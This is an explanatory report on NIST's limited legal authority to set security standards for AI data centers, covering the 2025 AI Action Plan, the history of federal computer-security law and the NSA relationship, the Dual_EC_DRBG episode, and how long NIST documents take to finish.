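# NIST and security standards for AI data centers: what it can set, who can enforce them, and what slows federal agencies

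## NIST, AI data centers and the reason for a security standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, keep official time, sell reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and study subjects from building fires to quantum computing. They also write documents on computer security. US government agencies must follow many of these documents, and many private companies adopt them by choice. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of such a document for AI data centers, the facilities used to train and run AI models.

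NIST measures, tests and advises, but it does not regulate private firms. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. That agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results, and then prescribes national safety standards. NIST also has laboratories and publishes its work, but it has no comparable power to impose standards on private firms. A private company does not break the law merely by ignoring NIST's advice on securing its computers.

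NIST's guidance can be voluntary even when Congress orders it. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and NIST wrote one. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, describes the framework as voluntary. Congress can therefore order NIST to write a document and go years without requiring companies to follow it.

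### Standards, guidelines, rules, controls, baselines and overlays

Standards usually aren't laws, but much of the confusion about NIST arises because the word "standard" sounds like law. Smoke alarms in rented houses can illustrate this term and five related ones.

A *standard* is a document that sets out technical requirements precisely enough that two people who test the same object independently will reach the same result. A standard for smoke alarms would specify how loud the siren must be at a fixed distance and the density of smoke that must set it off. A *guideline* is advice on doing something well, such as fitting an alarm on each floor and pressing the test button every month. Neither document by itself places a legal duty on a landlord.

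A *rule* is a legally binding requirement that an agency issues under power given by Congress. Suppose Congress has given a housing agency power over rented homes, and the agency orders every landlord to install alarms that meet the standard or face a fine. The standard has not changed, and the engineers who wrote it have gained no new powers, but landlords must now meet it because an agency with legal authority requires them to.

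The other three terms describe what goes inside a document. A *control* is a single requirement, such as a working alarm in every bedroom. A *baseline* is a standard set of controls for the ordinary case, such as the bedroom alarms, a fire blanket in the kitchen and a front door that opens from the inside without a key. An *overlay* adapts the baseline to one kind of house. For deaf tenants, it would replace the alarm's siren with a flashing light and a pad that shakes the bed, and leave the blanket and door requirements unchanged. The overlay's writer can build on the baseline, and a landlord who already meets the baseline only has to make the changes.

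In computer security, a control might be a rule against logging in with only a password. A baseline would be the set of controls for an ordinary office system, and an overlay would adjust that set for something like a hall full of AI chips.

Official usage is looser than these definitions. Politicians who ask NIST for a "standard" often get what is, strictly, a guideline, and the July 2026 draft is a guideline in this sense. (One class of NIST standards does bind federal agencies, but it does not by itself bind private companies.)

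### What an attacker would want from an AI data center

NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the web page for a July 2026 workshop, describes AI data centers as the computing infrastructure behind AI training, inference and applications. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for users. Both need many specialized chips, fast connections between them, storage, and a lot of power and cooling. The administration's 2025 order on faster data center permits covers projects that draw more than 100 megawatts, about the average use of 80,000 American homes.

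There are many more ordinary data centers than AI ones, but AI's share is growing. New America, a think tank in Washington, counted over 10,000 data centers worldwide in 2025 and cited a forecast that demand would triple by 2030, with AI accounting for nearly 70 percent of it.

The most obvious thing to steal is the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The owner still has the original after the theft, so nothing visibly goes missing, and no one can recall the copy. New America adds that a thief can use a stolen model to build similar ones with fewer resources, and to work out how to plant vulnerabilities or biased outputs.

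A thief might also want a developer's training methods, which include the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the record of which experiments failed. These methods can help the thief build a better model, while stolen weights lose value once a better model comes out. Methods are also harder to protect than weights because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and on their laptops, often far from the data center, so a standard for the building can protect them only in part.

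An attacker may also want to sabotage a data center rather than steal from it. By altering the training data or the weights, they may be able to make a model misbehave in ways its owner does not notice. They can also stop a training run or wreck the chips if they can reach the pumps and power equipment. NIST put the computers that control such machinery, known as operational technology, on the workshop's agenda alongside the supply chain, facility construction, and physical and personnel security.

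### Why ordinary security falls short

Data centers already have guards, cameras, locked cages and security teams. Why is that not enough?

Commercial data centers sell reliability and keep their customers' data apart. Their security is designed mostly to stop criminals, who want money and often give up if a break-in would cost more than it would earn. An intelligence service doesn't need to make a profit, so the same defenses work poorly against it. It can save an unpublished software flaw for one target, spend years getting a recruit hired, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building.

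Model weights are also harder to protect than an archive, because a company cannot keep them offline while millions of people are using the model. Copies have to be on many chips at once, accessible to the software that serves the model and the staff who maintain that software. An attacker could reach the weights through the chips, the software or the staff.

New America cites a 2024 memorandum in which President Biden treated data centers as a critical part of US infrastructure, with attacks by other countries in mind. But protecting critical infrastructure is mainly about keeping services running, and someone can copy a file out of a data center without disrupting its service. New America objects that officials had mostly handled AI data centers as part of traditional data centers and critical infrastructure, with no separate effort on security requirements for them. That was a fair description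 of policy in 2025, though some companies may do much more to guard their model weights than anyone requires.

### The AI Action Plan's instruction

The federal government took up the problem on July 23, 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies on innovation, infrastructure and international affairs. One recommendation was to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers", in words that ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is a private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.) The White House named four leaders for the work:

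- the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War;
- the intelligence community, meaning the country's spy agencies taken together;
- the National Security Council, the president's own forum for security policy;
- NIST, including its center for AI testing, then called CAISI.

They were to work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research and development centers, which are outside research organizations with long-term government support. The White House gave no deadline.

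The context of the request for a standard on "high-security AI data centers" is narrower than the name suggests. In the outline of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, it falls under a heading about data centers for military and intelligence use. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee says the purpose is to protect sensitive government AI workloads from attacks by other states. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the facilities must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". But the leading American models belong to private companies, which train them and serve them to the public from commercial data centers. A standard that applied only to the government's own workloads would not cover most of the model weights worth stealing.

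The request also had no legal force. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the plan is not formally binding and does not require federal agencies or private companies to take specific actions. NIST still took up the recommendation, and its workshop opened on July 22, 2026, one day short of a year after the plan came out. The workshop's aims included hearing what the community needed and defining future directions. The organizing team had four people from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, two from CAISI and three from a military supercomputing program. Nobody on it came from the National Security Council or, apparently, from an intelligence agency, although the list of organizers may not show everyone involved.

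### CAISI, CAISSI and "super intelligence"

The center inside NIST has had three names since 2023, all of which appear in official documents. The Biden administration set it up that year as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) shows the new name in use by October 28.

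In 2025 Lutnick asked the center to be industry's main point of contact for AI testing, to evaluate American and foreign models for national security risks, to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and to help NIST with guidelines. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks under the center's new name, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of them concern testing models. The only one that covers protecting data centers is the general task of developing guidelines for the security of AI systems, so the center does not set binding requirements for data centers, despite the word "Standards" in its name.

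The latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The new term can mislead because, outside government, superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which has no such threshold and covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set.

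For now, the change is only in vocabulary. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them separately, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the statutes that mention AI. That period ran out at the end of November 2026, but only Congress can enact such a proposal.

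Until it does, both sets of terms will be in use. NIST had retitled its general AI topic page *Super intelligence* by September 30, the day after the order, yet CAISSI's page still lists a "CAISI" assessment of a Chinese model. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy in December, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". An "SI data center" in a federal document from late 2026 is therefore an AI data center. It need not contain anything smarter than a person, and the wording alone does not bring it under a different law.

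### Two questions

The White House asked for a security standard in its AI Action Plan, which is not binding. NIST, one of the bodies chosen to lead the work, cannot compel private companies to act, and its AI center works with developers through voluntary agreements. A well-written standard may still help a good deal, since companies often follow NIST's advice voluntarily. But a company can decline advice it finds too expensive, and protection against a foreign intelligence service is likely to be expensive. That leaves the questions of who can make the standard binding on the companies that hold the model weights, and how fast they could do it, given that it took a year to get from the Action Plan to a workshop and a first draft.

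## How Congress gave NIST its role in computer security

Congress gave NIST a role in computing in 1965 to save money, and added security to that role later. Many of the limits on NIST's role come from a long argument over the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that protects the government's secret communications and breaks other countries' codes. Congress eventually made NIST responsible for security standards for the government's unclassified civilian computers and left military and intelligence systems to others. It gave neither agency general power over private companies' computers.

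### The Brooks Act of 1965

In the 1960s federal agencies were buying many computers with little coordination. According to CIA notes of a briefing in December 1965, an official from the government's purchasing agency put the cost at 3 percent of the federal budget and rising. Machines from different makers often could not exchange data, so an agency that had bought from one company found it expensive to switch to another.

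Congress responded with the Brooks Act (*Public Law 89-306*, 1965), named after Representative Jack Brooks of Texas. The act put the General Services Administration in charge of buying computers. It also authorized the Secretary of Commerce to advise agencies, pay for research and recommend uniform standards to the president. The Secretary's technical staff for this work were at the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which Congress renamed NIST in 1988.

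This power was weak because the Secretary could only recommend. The act also has no provision on keeping intruders out of computers, and it did not work especially well even for its original purpose. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *The Federal Information Processing Standards Program* (1978) that agencies were not fully using existing standards and that many were still locked into their suppliers. But the act had made NBS the government's standards office for computers, and NBS used that position to move into security.

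### The Data Encryption Standard and NSA's part in it

In 1972 NBS began looking for a standard way to encrypt the government's unclassified data. An encryption algorithm scrambles data with a secret key, and a good one stays secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. NBS planned to publish its algorithm in full. Almost everyone who knew how to judge an encryption algorithm worked for a military or intelligence organization, so NBS asked NSA for help.

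NBS issued a public call for algorithms in May 1973 and received nothing suitable. A second call in August 1974 brought in a design from IBM. NSA evaluated it and recommended changes, which IBM made. NBS issued the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

Outside cryptographers objected to two features of DES. IBM had altered the S-boxes, the tables central to the scrambling, and would not publish all its reasons because NSA had asked it to keep some of them secret. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let NSA read encrypted messages. They also thought the 56-bit key was too short. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. At an NBS workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key in a day.

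A Senate staff inquiry cleared NSA of tampering. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that IBM had designed the algorithm and made the decisions about it, but also that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective from around 2000, the altered S-boxes protected DES against attacks that nobody had described publicly in the 1970s. But the shorter key proved to be a weakness. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used about $130,000 worth of custom chips to build a machine that could find a DES key in four and a half days on average.

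So NSA's advice had strengthened one part of the standard and weakened another. Outsiders couldn't tell which was which at the time because the reasons were secret. NBS had got a far better algorithm than it could have produced or checked alone, but many of the people it wanted to use the algorithm suspected a trick.

### NSDD-145: NSA takes the lead

NBS had been in charge of the final decision on DES. In September 1984 President Reagan changed that with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive made the director of NSA "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems, with authority to review and approve all security standards for them. NBS could still issue security standards, but only those that a steering group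 of senior officials approved. The national security adviser chaired the group, and the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included NBS, was not a member.

There was a reasonable case for this. Pieces of unclassified information can reveal a secret when someone puts them together, and NSA had the expertise and budget to protect such information. Civilian agencies were also doing badly on their own. In 1985, GAO surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, fraud or error. GAO had recommended a single point of leadership, but it complained in *Computer Security Research and Training Act of 1985, H.R. 2889* (1985) that the directive did not settle how to divide responsibilities between the Defense Department and the civilian agencies.

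The scope of "sensitive" information caused most of the alarm. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). Its definition of "sensitive" included economic, financial, industrial, agricultural and other kinds of government information. Raymond Kammer, then deputy director of NBS, told Congress that it covered any data anyone would spend money on.

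The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that became the act, records both sides' arguments. The president of Mead Data Central, which sold access to the Nexis news database, feared that officials would restrict unclassified material merely because it was in a computer. Bankers relied on DES to transfer money and complained that NSA had said it would stop certifying the standard after 1988. Jack Brooks told the committee that NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". William Odom, NSA's director, replied that giving the job to NBS would duplicate work NSA was already doing.

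Odom was right about the duplication, since the government would need security experts in two places. Most members of Congress evidently thought the duplication was worthwhile if it kept a secret agency from deciding how civilian departments handled ordinary information. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987, while negotiating with the committees over the bill.

### The Computer Security Act of 1987

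The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), which Reagan signed on January 8, made the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, responsible for standards and guidelines to protect sensitive unclassified information in "Federal computer systems". These include systems that a contractor runs for the government to carry out a federal function, so the act covered some privately owned computers, but only because of the work they did for an agency.

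The act also changed who made the final decisions. NBS was to use NSA's technical guidelines only to the extent it judged them suitable. The Secretary of Commerce could make standards mandatory for federal systems. The president could overrule the Secretary, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress promptly.

Congress excluded two kinds of system. The first was any system that agencies protected at all times under the procedures for classified information. The second was the military and intelligence systems that Congress had exempted from the Brooks Act in 1981, in an amendment named after Senator John Warner. The amendment covers systems for intelligence work, codebreaking, military command and weapons, and others critical to military or intelligence missions. Today's exclusion of *national security systems* from NIST's standards comes from these exceptions.

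The act also let NBS help private companies use its work if they asked, but Congress specified that the act should not be read as authorizing any agency to regulate the use, transfer or sale of "privately-owned information". The members who wrote that provision were thinking of companies like Mead Data Central, but a modern AI developer's model weights would also fit the phrase.

### The 1989 memorandum and its critics

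NIST gave back some of this authority little more than a year after the act took effect. In March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and William Studeman, the director of NSA, signed a memorandum of understanding on how to carry out the act. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) described the agreement as an effort to better protect federal computers, but Congress's auditors viewed it less favorably.

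The memorandum set up a working group of six people, three each from NIST and NSA, to review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and from there it could go through the National Security Council to the president. Nobody was to act on the matter in the meantime. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989), Milton Socolar of GAO pointed out that Congress had wanted NSA to be a consultant, but NSA now seemed able to hold up a NIST project simply by disagreeing with it. An early appeal to the president would also bypass the act's requirement to notify Congress.

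NIST answered that the review covered only research projects that had not yet begun and gave NSA no veto over standards. Socolar thought this still left NSA with a lot of influence, but acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce and that NIST might assert itself in practice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was harsher. In *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a background page on the law, it accused NSA of trying to take back the authority Congress had given NIST and traced the Clipper Chip to the working group. The government would have held copies of the keys to this 1990s encryption chip.

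In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), which rescinded NSDD-145. The directive kept the NSA director as National Manager, but only for national security systems, and gave no authority to set policy for other systems. That formal boundary has stayed in roughly the same place since. The directive did not address NSA's informal influence over NIST's cryptography.

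### FISMA: no more waivers

Compulsory standards have little effect if agencies can exempt themselves. Under the 1987 act, the Secretary of Commerce could waive a standard that would harm an agency's mission or cost it too much, and could let agency heads grant waivers themselves. Congress repealed the Brooks Act in 1996, as Route Fifty reported in *Congress passes IT overhaul* (1996), but the replacement law kept both the Secretary's power over standards and the waivers.

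The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) ended the waivers. Since then, agencies have had to follow any Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) that the Secretary of Commerce makes compulsory. Congress also told NIST to write standards for sorting federal systems by risk and for the minimum security that each category needs. Setting compulsory standards is the strongest power in NIST's remit, though it formally belongs to the Secretary, who approves the standards that NIST drafts.

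Congress rewrote the law as the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which gave the Department of Homeland Security a bigger part in running civilian agencies' security and left NIST's job largely unchanged. The U.S. Code still directs NIST to write standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for the systems that agencies use and those that others run on their behalf. It also still provides that these standards and guidelines "shall not apply to national security systems".

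### The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014

None of this dealt with private companies that do no work for the government, including many that run power grids, banks and telephone networks. In 2012 the Senate twice failed to advance a bill on the security of such critical infrastructure. Business groups feared it would lead to regulation, even after its sponsors made the standards voluntary. President Obama then ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry, and NIST published it in February 2014.

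That December, Congress wrote the same approach into law in the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*. The act directs NIST to support the development of "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" standards and practices to reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure. In this work, NIST may not require anyone to use a particular solution or product, or to design a product in a particular way.

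The act also protects companies that give NIST information for this voluntary work. Under section 272(e) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, no federal, state, tribal or local agency may use that information to regulate anyone. Companies must still report whatever other laws require.

If an AI developer told NIST, as part of this work, that its engineers could copy model weights onto their laptops, a regulator could not use that admission as the basis for a rule, even one that applied only to other companies. This restriction should make companies more candid. But the people who write the best-informed guidance cannot simply pass their evidence to a regulator, which would have to spend time collecting its own.

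The protection applies only to information given for the critical-infrastructure work, which may not include everything NIST does on AI data centers. As worded, it also covers only what companies tell NIST, so a regulator could still require them to follow the finished document NIST publishes.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG episode

People follow voluntary standards only if they trust whoever writes them. In 2013, NIST lost a good deal of that trust over a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). NIST had published it in 2006 as one of four approved methods in a guideline, Special Publication 800-90.

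Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the encryption algorithm is.

Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step, the generator held a secret number *s*. It released most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *sQ* as its random output, then used the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number.

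This is safe if nobody knows how *P* and *Q* are related. But there is always some number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Finding *e* from the two points alone is not feasible, but a person who chose the points could have picked *e* first and kept it. That person could reconstruct *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *e* to get *esQ*, which equals *sP*. Since *sP* gives the next secret number, they could then predict everything the generator produced from that point on. The generator omitted 16 bits of each output, so reconstructing *sQ* meant trying about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

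In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that a back door in the generator was possible, but they did not accuse anyone of putting one there. The generator's points had come from NSA, however, and NIST had not published how NSA chose them. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, so there was little technical reason to use it. NIST left it in the guideline for another six years.

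On September 5, 2013, The New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described an NSA program whose aims included influencing commercial encryption standards. According to the Times, internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson had found. NIST denied that it would deliberately weaken a standard. Within days, it advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the guideline for public comment.

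In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly building in a back door. NIST removed the generator from its draft guideline in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

NSA has never admitted planting the weakness, and nobody has published the number *e*, but the circumstantial case is strong. In 2015 NSA's former research director, Michael Wertheimer, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after 2007. Later that year Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which probably let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic. A weakness of this kind is dangerous even to people who trust NSA completely, because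 someone else can replace *Q* and exploit it.

NIST asked its main outside advisory committee to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The committee brought in seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and reported in July 2014. Several of the experts criticized NIST for deferring too readily to NSA. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly and draw more on outside researchers. It said NIST could keep asking NSA for advice but had to be able to judge that advice for itself and reject it when necessary. It also recommended that NIST review the legal requirement to consult NSA and propose changes wherever that requirement hindered good standards.

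### Why NIST still needs NSA

NIST keeps asking NSA for help partly because Congress requires it to consult that agency and others, so that civilian and military standards do not needlessly conflict. NIST has also depended on NSA's people from the start. Dennis Branstad and Miles Smid, who worked on DES at NBS, had both come from NSA. In 1987 Kammer told Congress that NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

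NSA's two jobs conflict, though. Its defenders want encryption that nobody can break, while its codebreakers benefit when foreign targets use encryption that NSA can break. Because NIST's standards are public and used worldwide, a standard can serve either purpose. An outsider who reads an unexplained NSA recommendation has no good way to know which side of the agency it came from. The suspicious-looking change to the S-boxes in DES turned out to be an improvement, but the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG was very probably right.

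Before the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, NIST had already found a partial remedy for suspicion about its cryptographic standards. When it set out to replace DES in 1997, it held an open competition. It received 21 candidate algorithms, published the 15 that met its criteria and let cryptographers everywhere try to break them. NIST wrote in its retrospective that this openness "virtually precludes suspicion of secret trap doors", which was a fair claim about the competition. Dual_EC_DRBG, published a few years later, did not go through a similar process.

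Doing the same for an AI data center would be harder. Academics can attack a published algorithm without special access, but they cannot easily find out how a foreign intelligence service recruits technicians or tampers with a shipment of servers. Much of what the government knows about that is classified. NIST would have to take some of NSA's advice on the threat without being able to publish the evidence, and companies would have to decide whether to believe that advice.

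### Where the remit stops

Suppose a company runs three halls of identical AI chips on one site. The Department of Agriculture uses one hall for an unclassified assistant that answers farmers' questions, an intelligence agency uses another to analyze classified reports, and the company trains its own models in the third.

NIST has the most authority over the Agriculture hall, because the company runs that system on behalf of a federal agency. NIST can write standards and guidelines for it, and the Secretary of Commerce can make the standards compulsory, with no option for the Agriculture Department to waive them. Even here, the department is responsible for making sure the company complies, and NIST cannot fine anyone.

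The intelligence hall is a national security system, so NIST's standards do not automatically apply there, though the officials responsible for it can choose to adopt them. This is a problem for the standard that the AI Action Plan called for, because many of the military and intelligence data centers it was meant for would fall outside NIST's authority.

For the hall where the company trains its own models, NIST can do research, publish guidelines, bring companies together to agree on good practice, and help those that ask. These statutes do not let it inspect the hall or order the company to protect its model weights.

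## What legal force a NIST document has and how long one takes to write

Some of NIST's security documents bind every federal agency, and others bind nobody. A document's force depends on the series NIST publishes it in and on orders from outside NIST, mostly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend money and manage their computers.

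### Four kinds of document

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) have the most legal force of any NIST documents because the Secretary of Commerce can make them compulsory for federal agencies. Under 40 U.S.C. § 11331, the Secretary has six months to decide whether to issue a standard NIST proposes, and must make it binding if it sets minimum security requirements. Only about a dozen FIPS are in force, and most deal with cryptography.

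*Special Publications* (SPs) are guidelines, and there are far more of them. The publication history in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) indicates that NIST's Editorial Review Board approves them. The Secretary doesn't sign them. On its own, an SP is advice, but in 2016 OMB used Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*, to order agencies to apply SPs. A circular is a standing instruction to federal agencies. The CIO Council describes circulars as one of OMB's main ways of giving agencies detailed directions.

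Under the circular, FIPS are mandatory. Agencies must also apply NIST's guidelines, but they have latitude in how they do it, so two agencies can adopt different solutions that both comply. A new system must comply from the day it goes into use, while an existing one usually has a year from the document's publication.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, is a guideline that gets much of its force from FIPS 200, a short standard from 2006. FIPS 200 sets minimum requirements in 17 areas and requires agencies to meet them with controls from the catalog. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much harm a breach would do, and starts from the baseline for that rating. NIST can therefore change what agencies must do by revising the guideline, without going back to the Secretary. Agencies can also adjust a baseline if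 they write down their reasons, and OMB allows an overlay to be looser or stricter than the baseline.

An agency that neglects SP 800-53 can expect a bad report from its inspector general and questions from OMB. But an outsider can't use OMB's circular to sue the agency, because OMB specified that the circular creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

NIST wrote the *Cybersecurity Framework* on President Obama's orders and revised it in 2024. It lists results that an organization should aim for, sorted under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each organization decides how to achieve them. The framework is voluntary, but federal agencies have to use it because President Trump ordered them to in 2017.

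*Interagency reports*, which NIST also calls internal reports, have the least force. OMB describes them as technical research for a specialized audience, and agencies have to apply one only when OMB specifically directs them to.

Congress also restricts the standards and guidelines NIST writes for agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section, NIST must let the public comment and allow alternatives that protect equally well. As in its voluntary work on critical infrastructure, it may not require a specific product or solution. For an AI data center, NIST could ask that model weights stay unreadable to anyone who taps the memory of a running chip, but it could not tell the operator to buy a particular manufacturer's chip. This restriction is sensible when many suppliers compete, but it may be awkward for AI chips, where only one or two products could meet a requirement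 even if it names none.

### The preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to prefer *voluntary consensus standards* to standards they write themselves, and OMB (2016) explains how in Circular A-119. Such a standard comes from a body that is open to interested parties, lets no single interest dominate, hears appeals and works by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. NIST's own guidelines don't fit this description well, because NIST takes comments from everyone but makes the final decision itself.

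When agencies buy things or write regulations, they must use consensus standards instead of ones the government has written for its own use, unless that would be illegal or impractical. An agency that uses a government standard instead must explain why in a report sent to OMB through NIST.

This probably wouldn't stop a regulator from using a NIST document for AI data centers. OMB's definition of "impractical" covers any private standard that would be ineffective or less useful than another, and agencies may write their own where no suitable one exists. No private body appears to have published a consensus standard for protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service. But if the industry wrote a weak standard first, a regulator that preferred NIST's version would have to explain in writing why the industry's was not good enough. AI companies that expect regulation therefore have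 a reason to start writing a standard early.

OMB also asks agencies to prefer performance standards, which specify a result, over ones that prescribe a method. For example, a performance standard might require that no one person can copy the weights out of the building, whereas a prescriptive one might require two locks on the server room door. Performance standards stay useful longer and allow new methods, but they can be harder to check. An inspector can count locks in a minute, while checking that no one person could get the weights out might take a team of specialists weeks.

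### From workshop to final text

NIST usually begins with a workshop or a short concept paper, to learn what people want from a document. Its staff, often with outside experts, then write an *initial public draft* and invite comments, usually for a month or two. They revise the text, sometimes publish another draft, and send the result to the Editorial Review Board. A FIPS also needs the Secretary's approval and notices in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.

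SP 800-234, a security overlay for supercomputers, took a year to go from public draft to final text. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adjusted 60 controls from SP 800-53 for machines that security must not slow down much. Only two of the 17 authors worked for NIST. The others came from places such as the national laboratories, NASA, a military supercomputing program and universities. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) published the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, on May 1, 2025, and asked for comments by July 3. NIST then extended the deadline to August 4. The final text came out on May 4, 2026, according to NIST's web page *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017), which is still updated. Commenters had three months, and the revision and approval took another nine.

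### How long NIST documents have taken

The table covers six finished documents and two unfinished ones. The starting dates are rough, because NIST often discusses a subject for years before it announces a document.

| Document | Work began | First full draft | Final text | Total time | Draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Encryption Standard (FIPS 197) | January 1997 | February 2001 | November 2001 | 4 years 10 months | 9 months |
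| First post-quantum standards (FIPS 203, 204 and 205) | December 2016 | August 2023 | August 2024 | 7 years 8 months | 12 months |
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | February 2016 | August 2017 | September 2020 | 4 years 7 months | 37 months |
| Cybersecurity Framework, first version | February 2013 | October 2013 | February 2014 | 1 year | 4 months |
| SP 800-223, supercomputer security | 2016 | February 2023 | February 2024 | About 8 years | 12 months |
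| SP 800-234, supercomputer overlay | Unclear | May 2025 | May 2026 | At least 1 year | 12 months |
| Cyber AI Profile | February 2025 | Preliminary draft only | None by autumn 2026 | Unfinished | – |
| AI control overlays | August 2025 | Outline only | None by autumn 2026 | Unfinished | – |

Legal force explains little of the difference in how long NIST documents take to write. The binding encryption standards took years, but so did SP 800-223, which is only a guideline. In five of the six finished cases, NIST needed a year or less to get from the first full draft to the final text. Most of the difference comes from the time before anyone outside NIST saw a draft.

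For the encryption standards, NIST used that time to let people attack the candidates. The post-quantum standards are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. In 2022, more than four years after NIST received the candidates, researchers broke two that were still under consideration, one in a weekend on a laptop and the other in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had finished in three years, it might have standardized one of them.

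NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework quickly, in exactly a year, because President Obama's order of February 2013 set that deadline and most of the content already existed. NIST held five workshops, collected practices that companies and earlier standards had tried, and organized them under common headings. The framework's 2024 revision, which had no presidential deadline, took two years from the first request for comments.

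A presidential order without a deadline is not enough to get a NIST document written quickly. *NIST publishes guidance on securing high-performance computing systems* (Livesay, 2024) traces SP 800-223 to an Obama-era executive order, but the final text came out three years into the Biden administration. *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (Guo, 2024) dates the group behind the document to 2016. Writing it took somewhat less than the eight years from then to publication, since the group also had to find out what supercomputer operators needed.

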